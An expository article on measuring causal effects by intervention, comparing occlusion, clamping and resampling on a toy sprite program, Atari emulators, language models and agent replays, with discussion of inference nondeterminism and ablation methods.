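# Measuring causal effects by intervention: occluding, clamping and resampling internal state, compared with gradients and Integrated Gradients

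## What it means to measure an effect by intervention

Measuring an effect by intervention means changing one value inside a system, letting the rest of the system run normally, and comparing the new output with the old one. Neuroscientists do this when they damage part of a brain and see which behaviour disappears, and programmers do it when they overwrite a variable in a debugger to see whether a bug goes away.

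Interventions are unusually easy to make on computers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable of a neural network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. The same is true of a program running in an emulator, software that reproduces another machine, because the experimenter can read and write every byte of its memory. It is harder to specify exactly what was changed and to interpret the resulting difference in output.

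### State, steps, inputs and outputs

The state of a computing system is everything it carries from one moment to the next. A fixed rule, the step function, takes the current state and the current input and produces the next state. Inputs arrive from outside, like the position of a joystick. Outputs are whatever an observer decides to read, like the colour of a pixel. With s for the state, i for the input, y for the output and t for the number of steps so far:

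s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)) and y(t) = G(s(t)).

The Atari 2600, a home games console of the 1970s, is a useful real example because its state is small enough to list in full. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the console in software and checked their versions bit for bit against an existing emulator on 64 games. They describe the state as the processor's registers, 128 bytes of memory, a chip that handles the timer and the joystick, a chip that draws the picture, and the picture itself. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a register is a small storage cell inside a chip, often one byte wide, that the circuits work on directly. For the step function, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe how the processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, then either modifies its internal state or acts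 on the outside world.

Restarting an Atari console from exactly the same point requires the list of state that Maier and colleagues use, which includes the registers, the timer and the drawing chip as well as the console's 128 bytes of memory. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which presents a standard platform for research on Atari games, says those 128 bytes must hold a game's complete internal state, including the positions of objects, the time remaining and the player's health, but some cartridges carried extra memory.

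A neural network fits the same description, with activations in place of bytes. An activation is the number that one unit of the network computes while it processes an input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns the testing of causal claims about networks, uses a small example with input X, two layers of activations H1 and H2, and output Y:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

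In this example, the layers correspond to the steps. The network has no internal randomness, so the input determines every activation and the output.

Programs and some networks also feed values back into themselves, so a value can seem to be among its own causes. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, handle such networks by unfolding them in time. The value at step 1 and the value at step 2 become separate variables, and the first helps determine the second. A byte of memory can be treated the same way.

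### The sprite program

A machine much smaller than the Atari is enough to show how the measurements work. The sprite program moves a sprite (a small movable image, here one pixel wide) along a single row. It has three bytes of state and one input.

| Name | Starting value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | column of the sprite |
| c | 40 | colour of the sprite |
| u | 9 | unused: no rule reads it |
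| j | 0 | joystick (input) |

At each step, x grows by 1 if j = 1 and otherwise stays the same. Neither c nor u ever changes. The screen is a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, and pixel k shows c if k = x and 0 otherwise. At the start, the screen shows 0, 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, 0, 0.

This toy example resembles the Atari's drawing chip, which also has some registers for colours and others for the positions of sprites.

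### Intervening, and what counts as the effect

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system computes as before. The usual notation is do(v = a), which means "set v to a". The notation comes from the study of causation in statistics and artificial intelligence, and it already appears in a 1992 paper by Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl.

Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013, first presented in 1994) explains what the notation stands for. He describes a system as a collection of mechanisms, one for each variable. Each mechanism gives its variable's value as a function of the variable's direct causes and, in most real systems, some random disturbance. The simplest intervention replaces one mechanism with "X equals this value" and leaves the others unchanged. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes this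 in programming terms as replacing the line of the model that assigns a value to X with a line that assigns a constant.

Setting a variable by intervention removes its dependence on its causes but keeps its influence on other variables. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) gives the example of do(B = 7) in a model with three variables. The constant 7 replaces B's mechanism, and the other two mechanisms do not change. In a diagram of the model with an arrow from each cause to whatever depends on it, the intervention deletes the arrows that enter B and keeps the arrows that leave it.

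This is a "hard" intervention, which replaces a mechanism with a constant, for example by setting a neuron to zero. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define a "soft" intervention, which replaces a mechanism with another function, for example by swapping the computation of a group of neurons for a simpler formula. From here on, "intervention" without a qualifier means the hard kind.

For a system that runs in steps, do(v = a) is still a little ambiguous. One can set v once and let the program continue, set it again after every step, or copy in a value from another run, and these procedures measure different effects.

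The effect of an intervention is the output of the original run minus the output of the run with the intervention:

effect of do(v = a) on y = y in the original run − y in the run with do(v = a).

Suppose we write 0 into c at the start of the sprite program. The sprite's column is still 3, the joystick is still at rest, and the rule for drawing the screen is unchanged. Pixel 3 goes from 40 to 0, so the effect of do(c = 0) on pixel 3 is 40 − 0 = 40.

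Some papers subtract in the opposite order. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the "individual causal effect" as the output with the intervention minus the output without it, which would turn this 40 into −40. The order changes only the sign, but anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check it. Here the original output comes first, so a positive effect means that the output was higher with the original value than with its replacement.

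The effect of 40 is specific to one output (pixel 3), one replacement value (0) and one run. Statisticians more often want an average effect over a population, because they can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also average over inputs, so that their picture of the network doesn't depend on a single example. This is reasonable, but an average can hide large effects. For example, a value that raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the output every time.

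### Why watching is not enough

Values that rise and fall with a system's output don't necessarily affect it, so recording them without intervening is easier but can mislead. Pearl gives the example of a barometer. A falling reading is evidence of a coming storm, but the same reading is not evidence if someone pushed the needle down by hand. Ordinary probability theory, applied to the event "the reading is x", would treat the two cases as equally informative.

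The same thing happens inside programs. Suppose a game stores the player's column in one byte, which the drawing routine reads. Another routine copies this byte into a second one on every frame, perhaps for a debugging display that the programmers later removed. Nothing reads the copy any more. Both bytes always match the player's position on the screen during normal play, so a recording of it can't be used to distinguish them. Overwriting each byte does distinguish them, because only a change to the original moves the player.

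According to Pearl, watching X and setting X give the same answer if every path in the diagram from X's direct causes to the output passes through X. The copied byte does not meet this condition, because its direct cause, the original byte, reaches the screen by a path that bypasses the copy.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a neural network with the same defect. It takes three numbers and returns their sum. One of its three hidden units computes the sum of the first two numbers, another computes the sum of all three, and the last repeats the third number. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the activations are 3, 6 and 3. Only the unit that holds 6 affects the output, because the other two have output weights of zero. Setting the first unit to a million therefore leaves the output at 6. Researchers often study networks with probes, small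 models trained to read a piece of information out of the activations. A probe would find the sum of the first two numbers in this network without error, which could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that the network adds in two stages.

These cases are constructed, but Jonas and Kording found the same problem in a system that nobody designed to illustrate it. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the Atari's processor while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each transistor as a neuroscientist treats a cell, plotting how often it switched on against the brightness of the most recent pixel. A few transistors showed strong "tuning" to brightness. The chip's design is public, however, and none of the five transistors they display is directly connected with the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.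 The transistors do have some influence on the screen, through long and highly nonlinear routes, so the correlation is not simply false as it is for the copied byte, but it is still a bad guide to what the transistors do.

Correlation can also miss a real effect. In the sprite program, c is 40 at every step, and a value that never varies can't correlate with anything. The intervention showed that c matters, which no recording of the program could do, however long.

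Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine what an experimenter may conclude about language models that refuse harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal across many prompts, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the test conditions. This doesn't establish that the activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result would carry over to new kinds of prompt. An intervention gives much better evidence about causes than a correlation does, but only about the change actually made.

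### Cheaper scores

Intervening on every component of a large network is slow because, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) observes, each component needs its own run from input to output, and large networks have a great many components. Gradients are much faster to compute, since one backward pass yields them for all components. A gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to a value, or the rate at which the output changes as the value changes by a very small amount. An attribution is a score meant to measure how much an input or internal value contributed to an output, and many attribution methods compute it from gradients.

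Researchers disagree about whether such a score is a causal effect. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that most attribution methods, including every method based on gradients, become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give a causal interpretation of Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path, by treating it as an average over many tiny interventions. They disagree partly because Sarpong and Commey are considering the process that produced the data, in which one feature may cause another, while Geiger, Lu and colleagues are considering only the network.

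Gradients can also miss real effects in practice. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, but when Maier and colleagues calculated the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick, they got exactly zero. *FlyHack* (2026) compares gradient-based scores with the results of replacing connections one at a time in a model of fly vision. There the scores did rank the important connections highly, but their sizes were meaningful only for the kind of replacement the researchers had matched them to.

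Two questions remain. The first is when an effect measured by changing a value and rerunning the system is exact, and what it is an exact measure of. The second is what the derivative-based scores, which take less compute, detect or miss.

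## Deterministic re-execution: why the measured effect can be exact

A deterministic system produces the same result whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. An experimenter can therefore run it twice, change one value in the second run, and attribute the whole difference in output to that change. Most of the work is making sure the starting state and the inputs are the same.

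### The procedure

Measuring one effect takes five steps:

1. Pause the system and save its full state.
2. Run it to the horizon, the step at which the experimenter reads the output. Record the output, along with every input and the moment it arrives.
3. Restore the saved state, feed in the recorded inputs and run to the horizon again without changing anything. Check that the output is identical.
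4. Restore the saved state once more, write the replacement value into the chosen variable, and run to the horizon with the recorded inputs.
5. Subtract the output of this run from the original output.

In the sprite program, suppose the player leaves the joystick at rest for one step and then pushes it for two. The sprite starts in column 3 and ends in column 5, so pixel 5 shows the colour 40. An unchanged replay gives the same screen. After do(x = 0), the same joystick movements take the sprite to column 2. The effect is 40 − 0 = 40 on pixel 5, 0 − 40 = −40 on pixel 2, and zero on every other pixel.

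More generally, let R(s, i) be the output at the horizon when the system starts in state s and receives inputs i. If s′ is the saved state with the replacement value written into it, then

effect = R(s, i) − R(s′, i).

Neither term contains anything random, so the difference has no sampling error. Suppose instead that the experimenter doesn't record the joystick, and that in each run the player pushes it or leaves it alone at random, with even odds at each step. The experimenter overwrites u, the byte that no rule reads. After three steps the sprite is in column 3, 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so two separate runs end in the same column only 5 times in 16. The other 11 times, overwriting the unused byte seems to have moved the sprite. An average over many runs would approach the correct effect, zero, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of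 runs, whereas a single pair of runs with the recorded joystick gives exactly zero.

Re-execution also removes confounding, where a common cause makes a value and an output vary together, as with the copied byte that always matched the player's position. Both runs have the same history up to the save point, and the experimenter chooses the replacement value, so no earlier event can explain a difference between the runs.

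The effect of −40 on pixel 2 still depends on the replacement value, the joystick movements, the horizon and the starting state. Here the replacement value is 0, and do(x = 1) would have no effect on that pixel. With the joystick at rest, the sprite would have stayed in column 0. After one step instead of three, pixel 2 is dark in both runs. If the colour in the starting state had been 90, the effect would have been −90. The result also assumes the same version of the program on the same kind of machine.

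Because the replay holds the inputs fixed, it measures only the effect on the machine and excludes the player's reaction. A player who saw the sprite jump to column 0 might push the joystick harder, but the replay repeats the original movements.

Programmers have long used saving, recording and replaying to find bugs, a technique called "execution replay". Oppitz (2003), in *A Particular Bug Trap*, proposed doing this for ordinary software by running it inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. He stresses that the experimenter must define the system's boundary precisely, because every input that crosses it must be recorded. This is not feasible for a whole desktop computer, because nobody can reproduce the exact timing of the hard disk. A virtual machine has a much smaller boundary. The main difficulty is interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work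 and run other code. Oppitz planned to record when each one arrived by counting instructions, but the built-in counters of the Intel and AMD chips he tested were too inaccurate. A PowerPC chip also miscounted, but by exactly one each time the processor entered or left an interrupt routine, so he could subtract the error.

### The unchanged replay as a test

Step 3 tests whether the result will be exact. If the output differs when nothing has been changed, something outside the saved state and the recorded inputs is affecting the run. The size of that difference is the noise floor. The experimenter can't distinguish a smaller effect from no effect, but when the noise floor is zero, even a one-bit difference is a real effect.

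A matching replay is evidence only about the outputs the experimenter compared, during the period of the comparison, on the path the original run took. An intervention can send the program into a routine the original run never entered, and that routine may read the clock or ask for a random number. It is therefore also worth running the program twice with the same intervention and checking that the two runs agree.

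### The Atari emulators

The Atari console shows what these checks involve on a real machine. Its processor, the 6507, is a cheaper version of the chip whose transistors Jonas and Kording simulated. It has only 13-bit memory addresses, so larger cartridges swap one 4-kilobyte page of the program for another as the game runs. The drawing chip has no frame buffer to store a complete picture, so the processor has to change the chip's registers while the television's beam sweeps across the screen. A sprite's column depends on when the program writes to one of these registers. Restoring a saved state that left out the machine's position within the current line could therefore produce the wrong screen even if every byte of memory were right.

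Maier and colleagues wrote two versions of the console, one in the programming language Julia and one in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. They checked both against XITARI, the emulator that DeepMind released with its early game-playing networks. XITARI should always do the same thing when given the same cartridge, sequence of joystick actions and seed (the number that starts a random number generator). The first of three automatic tests compared the registers, memory and drawing chip with XITARI's after every instruction. The second compared the two new versions with each other, to catch mistakes that one of them might share with XITARI. The third compared every pixel of the 210 × 160 picture. Both versions matched XITARI on all 64 games, in memory and on screen.

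This is strong evidence that the new emulators are faithful to XITARI, but the comparisons were short. After the start-up sequence, they covered 30 frames of memory and 60 frames of the screen, or about half a second and one second of play. Errors can first appear much later. At one setting, an approximate version of the emulator that the team built for work on gradients reproduced a game perfectly until frame 2,365, about 40 seconds in, when a single memory read rounded to the wrong number. The team also warns against comparing only the end of a run, because games rebuild much of their state on every frame and a run that has gone wrong can partly correct itself.

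Matching another emulator is also different from being repeatable. An emulator full of mistakes can still do exactly the same thing every time, and an experimenter would then measure exact effects in the wrong machine. XITARI, the standard that Maier and colleagues were trying to match, was not repeatable on one game.

That game's cartridge carried extra memory. The demonstration that plays when nobody is at the controls read this memory before anything had written to it and used the leftover contents as a source of random numbers. XITARI filled the extra memory with values seeded from the computer's clock and ignored the user's seed, so the demonstration looked different on every run. The console's own 128 bytes were identical each time, so the memory comparison passed and the fault was visible only on the screen. The team fixed the seed in both emulators and prepared a correction for XITARI.

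An unchanged replay of the memory alone would have missed this fault. Even a replay of the screen could have missed it, because the clock function XITARI called counts in whole seconds, so two runs started within the same second would have received the same seed. Replays are a better test when they start at different times and in a freshly launched program. Also saving the extra memory would have solved the problem for any run that began after start-up, because the saved state would then have included the random values.

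The team could also run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and get results bit-for-bit identical to a single run on an ordinary processor. This was possible because the emulators, unlike neural networks, only handle whole numbers. They store these in a floating-point format, which rounds numbers with too many significant digits but represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly.

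### Why neural networks don't always repeat themselves

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. A neural network computes each activation by adding thousands of products, so changing the order can alter the last digits of every activation.

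Thinking Machines Lab argues that unpredictable finishing times among a GPU's many cores are mostly not why the order of addition changes in language models, though many people assumed they were. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Some GPU programs do add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but the programs that compute a language model's output from its input usually don't. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes adding in order of arrival as uncommon in modern language models.

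The main cause is variation in batch size, the number of users' requests that a company serving a language model processes together. This number changes from moment to moment. The GPU's programs, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes because this is faster, so the arithmetic for a user's request varies slightly with how busy the server is. The server as a whole may be deterministic, but its inputs include other users' requests, which no single user can record. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a repeatable mode for the serving program SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation.

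These tiny differences can change the text a model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at "temperature 0" it always chooses the most probable one, so chance should play no part. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern when they ran requests alone and then on a busy server. The two texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens but diverged quickly after the first difference, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

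Changing the type of GPU has a larger effect than changing the batch. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of GPU at temperature 0. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31% and 100% of problems. On a single type of GPU, changes in the batch altered up to 25% of the texts.

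They also measured why a token flips. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and its choice flips only if rounding shifts the gap between the top two logits by more than the gap itself. With the usual 16-bit numbers, moving to another GPU shifted this gap by a median of 0.063. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, which is enough for a flip somewhere in a long text. Ten times less noise gives about ten times fewer flips, so more precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but never rules them out.

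Comparing output text is therefore a poor way to measure the noise floor, since it hides every change too small to flip a token and exaggerates the rest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) instead compared token probabilities over 50 runs, varying the other requests in the batch. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the tracked tokens had probabilities near zero and could hardly move, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of stability. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with the size of the batch.

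The conversion from logits to probabilities explains this. With only two possible tokens, a small shift d in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. The median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs would move a probability of 0.5 by about 0.016, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.0006. The noise floor for probabilities therefore varies from token to token, and anyone measuring an intervention's effect on a token's probability has to measure the noise floor for that token.

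### What it costs to remove the variation

The usual fix is a set of "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

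Thinking Machines Lab put the slowdown of its matrix multiplication at about 20%, but Gond and colleagues found that it reached 63% on their hardware. On a server handling 11 requests, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second if just one request needed to be repeatable, because the slower kernels then had to process the whole batch. They instead propose generating text with the fast kernels, rechecking it in blocks of a fixed size, and going back to the last matching token when the check fails.

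Neither method gives the same results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition for most of the network's arithmetic, and those parts then gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three types. In one of their tests, one token out of 381,426 still changed. They traced the change to the attention step, which combines information from different tokens and still used the GPU-specific kernels.

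A researcher who runs interventions on their own machine can often avoid these drawbacks. Gond and colleagues observe that most ordinary kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, so it is enough to use the same GPU, software and batch shape for the original run, the unchanged replay and the run with the intervention. The researcher also needs to feed in the text the same way each time, because some software adds in a different order when it processes a passage all at once rather than token by token. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking that a provider ran the model it advertises, similarly concludes that a checker can demand exact equality if the model, software and device are fixed, and otherwise has to compare results statistically.

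All of these runs contain the same rounding errors, so the measured effect is exact for the network as this software computes it on this GPU. The exact effect may differ slightly on another GPU, and both values differ slightly from what perfect arithmetic would give.

### Sampled text

Language models often choose tokens at random, according to their probabilities, which brings back the sampling error that replay is meant to remove. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.70, and an intervention on one activation lowers this to 0.60. A researcher who reads the probability in each run needs only two runs to measure the effect of 0.10. Estimating it from the answers alone, with 100 samples before the intervention and 100 after, would give a standard error of about 0.07.

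Fixing the seed makes the answers repeatable but harder to interpret. In a simple sampler, the seed determines a number between 0 and 1, and the model answers "yes" if that number is below the probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.60 in one run and 0.70 in the other, the same seed gives different answers only if its number falls between 0.60 and 0.70. Nine seeds in ten would show no effect, and one in ten would show a complete reversal. Each result is the exact effect for its seed, but none describes well what the intervention did to the model.

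Comparing probabilities is usually better, but it is more complicated in longer texts. After the first token that differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, so their probabilities are no longer directly comparable. Fu and colleagues stop comparing at that point, as do Cooper and colleagues. To continue the comparison, a researcher can treat the original text as a recorded input and feed it to both runs, whatever the model would have written.

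Hidden inputs can also look like noise. The template for one of the Llama models that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into every prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of the results seemed to vary with the hardware, although the date was the cause.

### Agents that act on outside systems

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, so part of its state is in the systems it acts on. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested how well agent runs can be replayed in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with databases and users. They took 71 recorded runs in which an agent had failed its task and re-ran the recorded code unchanged, without calling the language model again. They replayed each run twice with the declared settings, including the seed,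 and twice more with the random number generator reset before every step.

The number of successful replays depended on what had to match:

| What had to match in both replays | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

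One run did not finish within the time limit, so Liu and Lu recorded its final state as unknown instead of counting it as a mismatch. Most of the other failures came from logging in. AppWorld gives each login a credential with a partly random expiry time, which appears in the printed output. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, only one replayed successfully with the declared settings, compared with all 41 of the others. Most of these mismatches don't matter to an experimenter who reads only the databases, but they could matter a great deal to a live agent, which reads the printed output and might act on it.

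Even the strictest comparison missed some differences. In one case, both kinds of replay passed every check and their databases were identical, but their random number generators were in different states. Liu and Lu then requested a password reset code in both. The printed responses matched, but the databases now differed. When they set the two generators to the same state before the request, the difference disappeared. If one replay had been the original run and the other the run with an intervention, the experimenter would have blamed the intervention for a difference that the generators caused.

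The two replays in the same case had another hidden difference: one had issued 20 different login credentials, and the other had issued the same one repeatedly. When a user logs out, AppWorld cancels the credential, and it keeps the list of cancelled credentials outside the databases. After a logout, the earliest credential could still be used to add an entry to a playlist in the replay with 20 credentials, but not in the other. Forcing both replays to log out with that earliest credential made the addition fail in both, in two out of two pairs of runs. Forcing both to log out with a different credential made it succeed in both, though only one of the two planned pairs finished.

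Liu and Lu studied one old version of AppWorld and runs from a single agent, so their percentages may not carry over to other systems. They also replayed fixed code. If an intervention changes what an agent sees, the experimenter has to decide whether to repeat the recorded actions or let the model choose new ones. Repeating the actions measures the effect on the apps alone, while letting the model choose measures the effect on the agent and the apps together. The combined measurement is exact only if the experimenter controls the model's arithmetic, its random choices and the state of every app.

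## Occlusion, clamping and resampling ask different questions

An exact effect depends on what the experimenter writes into the system and on how long the write lasts. Occlusion writes an uninformative constant once. Clamping holds a value fixed for the whole run, and resampling writes a value taken from other runs or from a stated distribution. The three methods can give three different exact effects for the same byte in the same run.

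### What each operation measures

Let s[v ← a] be the state s with the variable v overwritten by a and everything else unchanged. As before, R(s, i) is the output at the horizon.

Occlusion with a constant b, usually zero or a mean, has the effect

R(s, i) − R(s[v ← b], i).

Experimenters use occlusion to test whether the output depends on a value being present. But a memory cell always holds some value, so occlusion actually compares the original value with its replacement, b.

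Clamping at a repeats the write after every step. The modified run starts from s′(0) = s[v ← a] and continues with

s′(t+1) = F(s′(t), i(t))[v ← a].

The effect is the original output at the horizon minus the output of the clamped run. Clamping shows whether the output depends on v changing over time. The result is clearest when a is the value v already has, because the first write then changes nothing and any effect must come from blocking later changes.

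Resampling draws a replacement value A from a distribution P. A single draw has the effect R(s, i) − R(s[v ← A], i), and the average over all possible draws is

R(s, i) − Σₐ P(a) R(s[v ← a], i).

Resampling shows whether the output depends on how the value differs from other plausible values. For a byte, the experimenter can calculate the average effect exactly with at most 256 runs. A group of neural activations has far too many possible values for that, so researchers average over a sample of draws. That average has sampling error, even though the effect of each draw is exact.

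### The operations in the sprite program

Suppose we occlude x with 0 at the start and read the screen immediately. Pixel 3 goes from 40 to 0 and pixel 0 goes from 0 to 40, so the effects are 40 and −40. Occluding u with 0 has no effect on any pixel.

Occluding x with 0 moves the sprite to column 0 instead of removing it, because 0 is an ordinary column. Occluding c with 0 does make the sprite disappear, because 0 is also the value of an empty pixel. Whether zero means "absent" therefore depends on how the program uses the value.

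Suppose we resample x, giving each column from 0 to 7 the same probability. Seven of the eight draws darken pixel 3, and the eighth, 3 itself, changes nothing. The average effect on pixel 3 is 7/8 × 40 = 35, and on every other pixel it is −5. An experimenter who drew only once and got 3 would wrongly conclude that x has no effect on the screen.

Clamping makes a difference only if something moves, so suppose the player pushes the joystick for four steps:

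| Intervention | Final column of the sprite |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| x = 0, written once before the first step | 4 |
| x = 3, written once before the first step | 7 |
| x clamped at 3 | 3 |
| j = 0 for the first step only | 6 |
| j = 0 for all four steps | 3 |

The sprite still moves four columns after a single write of 0 to x, because the program adds 1 to whatever x contains. Writing 3 once has no effect, since x is already 3. Clamping x at 3 has an effect of 40 on pixel 7 and −40 on pixel 3, which shows that the final picture depends on x changing.

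The colour c, by contrast, is always 40, so clamping it at 40 or resampling it from recorded runs has no effect. Occluding it with 0 turns the whole screen dark. A program can depend completely on a value that never varies, and clamping that value at its current level or resampling it from recorded runs would not reveal the dependence.

### Where to write, and how often

How long a single write lasts depends on the program. A new value in c lasts for the rest of the run because no rule changes c. Other programs recalculate a value just before using it, which overwrites any earlier write. The earlier write then has no effect, even if the output depends heavily on that value.

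The registers of the Atari's drawing chip often work this way. The processor keeps rewriting them during each frame, so a new value in a colour register may last for only part of the picture. If the program refreshes that register from a byte of memory, overwriting the byte has a longer-lasting effect. An experimenter who wants to control the register itself has to clamp it by rewriting it often enough. If the clamp acts only once per frame, the program can still change the register for the rest of the frame.

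The system receives new inputs at every step, so a single change to an input lasts for one step. In the table, setting j to 0 once leaves the sprite one column short, and setting it to 0 throughout leaves it four columns short. Changing an input also affects everything that reads it, while changing a byte of memory affects only whatever reads that byte later.

An emulator can also overwrite the program's instructions, since they are stored as numbers too. If we replace the instruction that adds 1 to x with one that does nothing, the sprite stays in column 3, just as it does when we clamp x at 3. The two interventions would have different effects if the program had a second rule for moving the sprite, such as sending it back to column 0 at the edge of the screen. Clamping x would block both rules, while changing the code would block only the first. Changing code is a soft intervention, and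 it usually takes only one write because programs rarely modify their own instructions.

In neural networks, it's easy to intervene in the wrong place. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, units that each carry information from some tokens to others. A layer mixes the results of its heads before passing them on. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) points out that a natural way of "zeroing a head" overwrites a slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those from zeroing each head before the mixing (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

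### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers who study neural networks call it ablation when they overwrite a component to simulate its removal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish several kinds. If A(x) is the value of a component when the network processes the input x, then

- zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0;
- mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over many inputs;
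- resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), where x′ is another input chosen at random.

Zero and mean ablation are forms of occlusion, and resample ablation is a form of resampling. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, makes the difference between zero and mean ablation clear by splitting a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x).

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the part specific to the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with δ(x′).

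Zero and mean ablation should therefore agree when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both to disable units involved in grammar and compared the resulting drops in accuracy. In five families of language models with average activations very near zero, the two sets of drops had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

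Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run that the researcher has chosen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. The researcher runs the original prompt and stores the activations, then runs a modified prompt that lacks the relevant information. The researcher then repeats one of these runs, replacing a single activation with its value from the other and letting the rest of the network compute as usual.

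GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". A modified prompt could use different names. Copying an activation from the modified run into the original run, called "noising", tests whether the model needed the original activation to answer "John". Copying an activation from the original run into the modified run, called "denoising", tests whether that activation is enough to bring back "John". The two tests can give different results because an activation may be necessary without being sufficient.

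Researchers also use the word "clamp" differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes zero ablation as clamping activations to zero. A network computes each activation once per pass, so a single write holds it fixed for that pass. But a language model makes a new pass for every token it generates, so the researcher has to choose whether to overwrite a head's output in one pass or in all of them. Here, "clamping" means overwriting it in every pass.

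### Massive activations: the same numbers, opposite findings

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report a finding that depends on the replacement value. Some language models contain a few activations that are far larger than the rest. They call an activation "massive" if its size is more than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They overwrote these activations in the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with their average value in a separate collection of texts. They calculated one average for the token at the start of a text and another for later tokens, because the two differ greatly.

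They then measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text and can't go below 1. These are their results on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

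A researcher who used only zero ablation on LLaMA-2-7B would conclude that the model can't work without these activations, while one who used only mean ablation would conclude that they don't matter. Both measurements are correct. The model depends on the activations being large, but their exact values carry almost no information about the particular text. In this they are like the colour c in the sprite program. Earlier research had suggested that they act as a constant bias that affects where the model attends.

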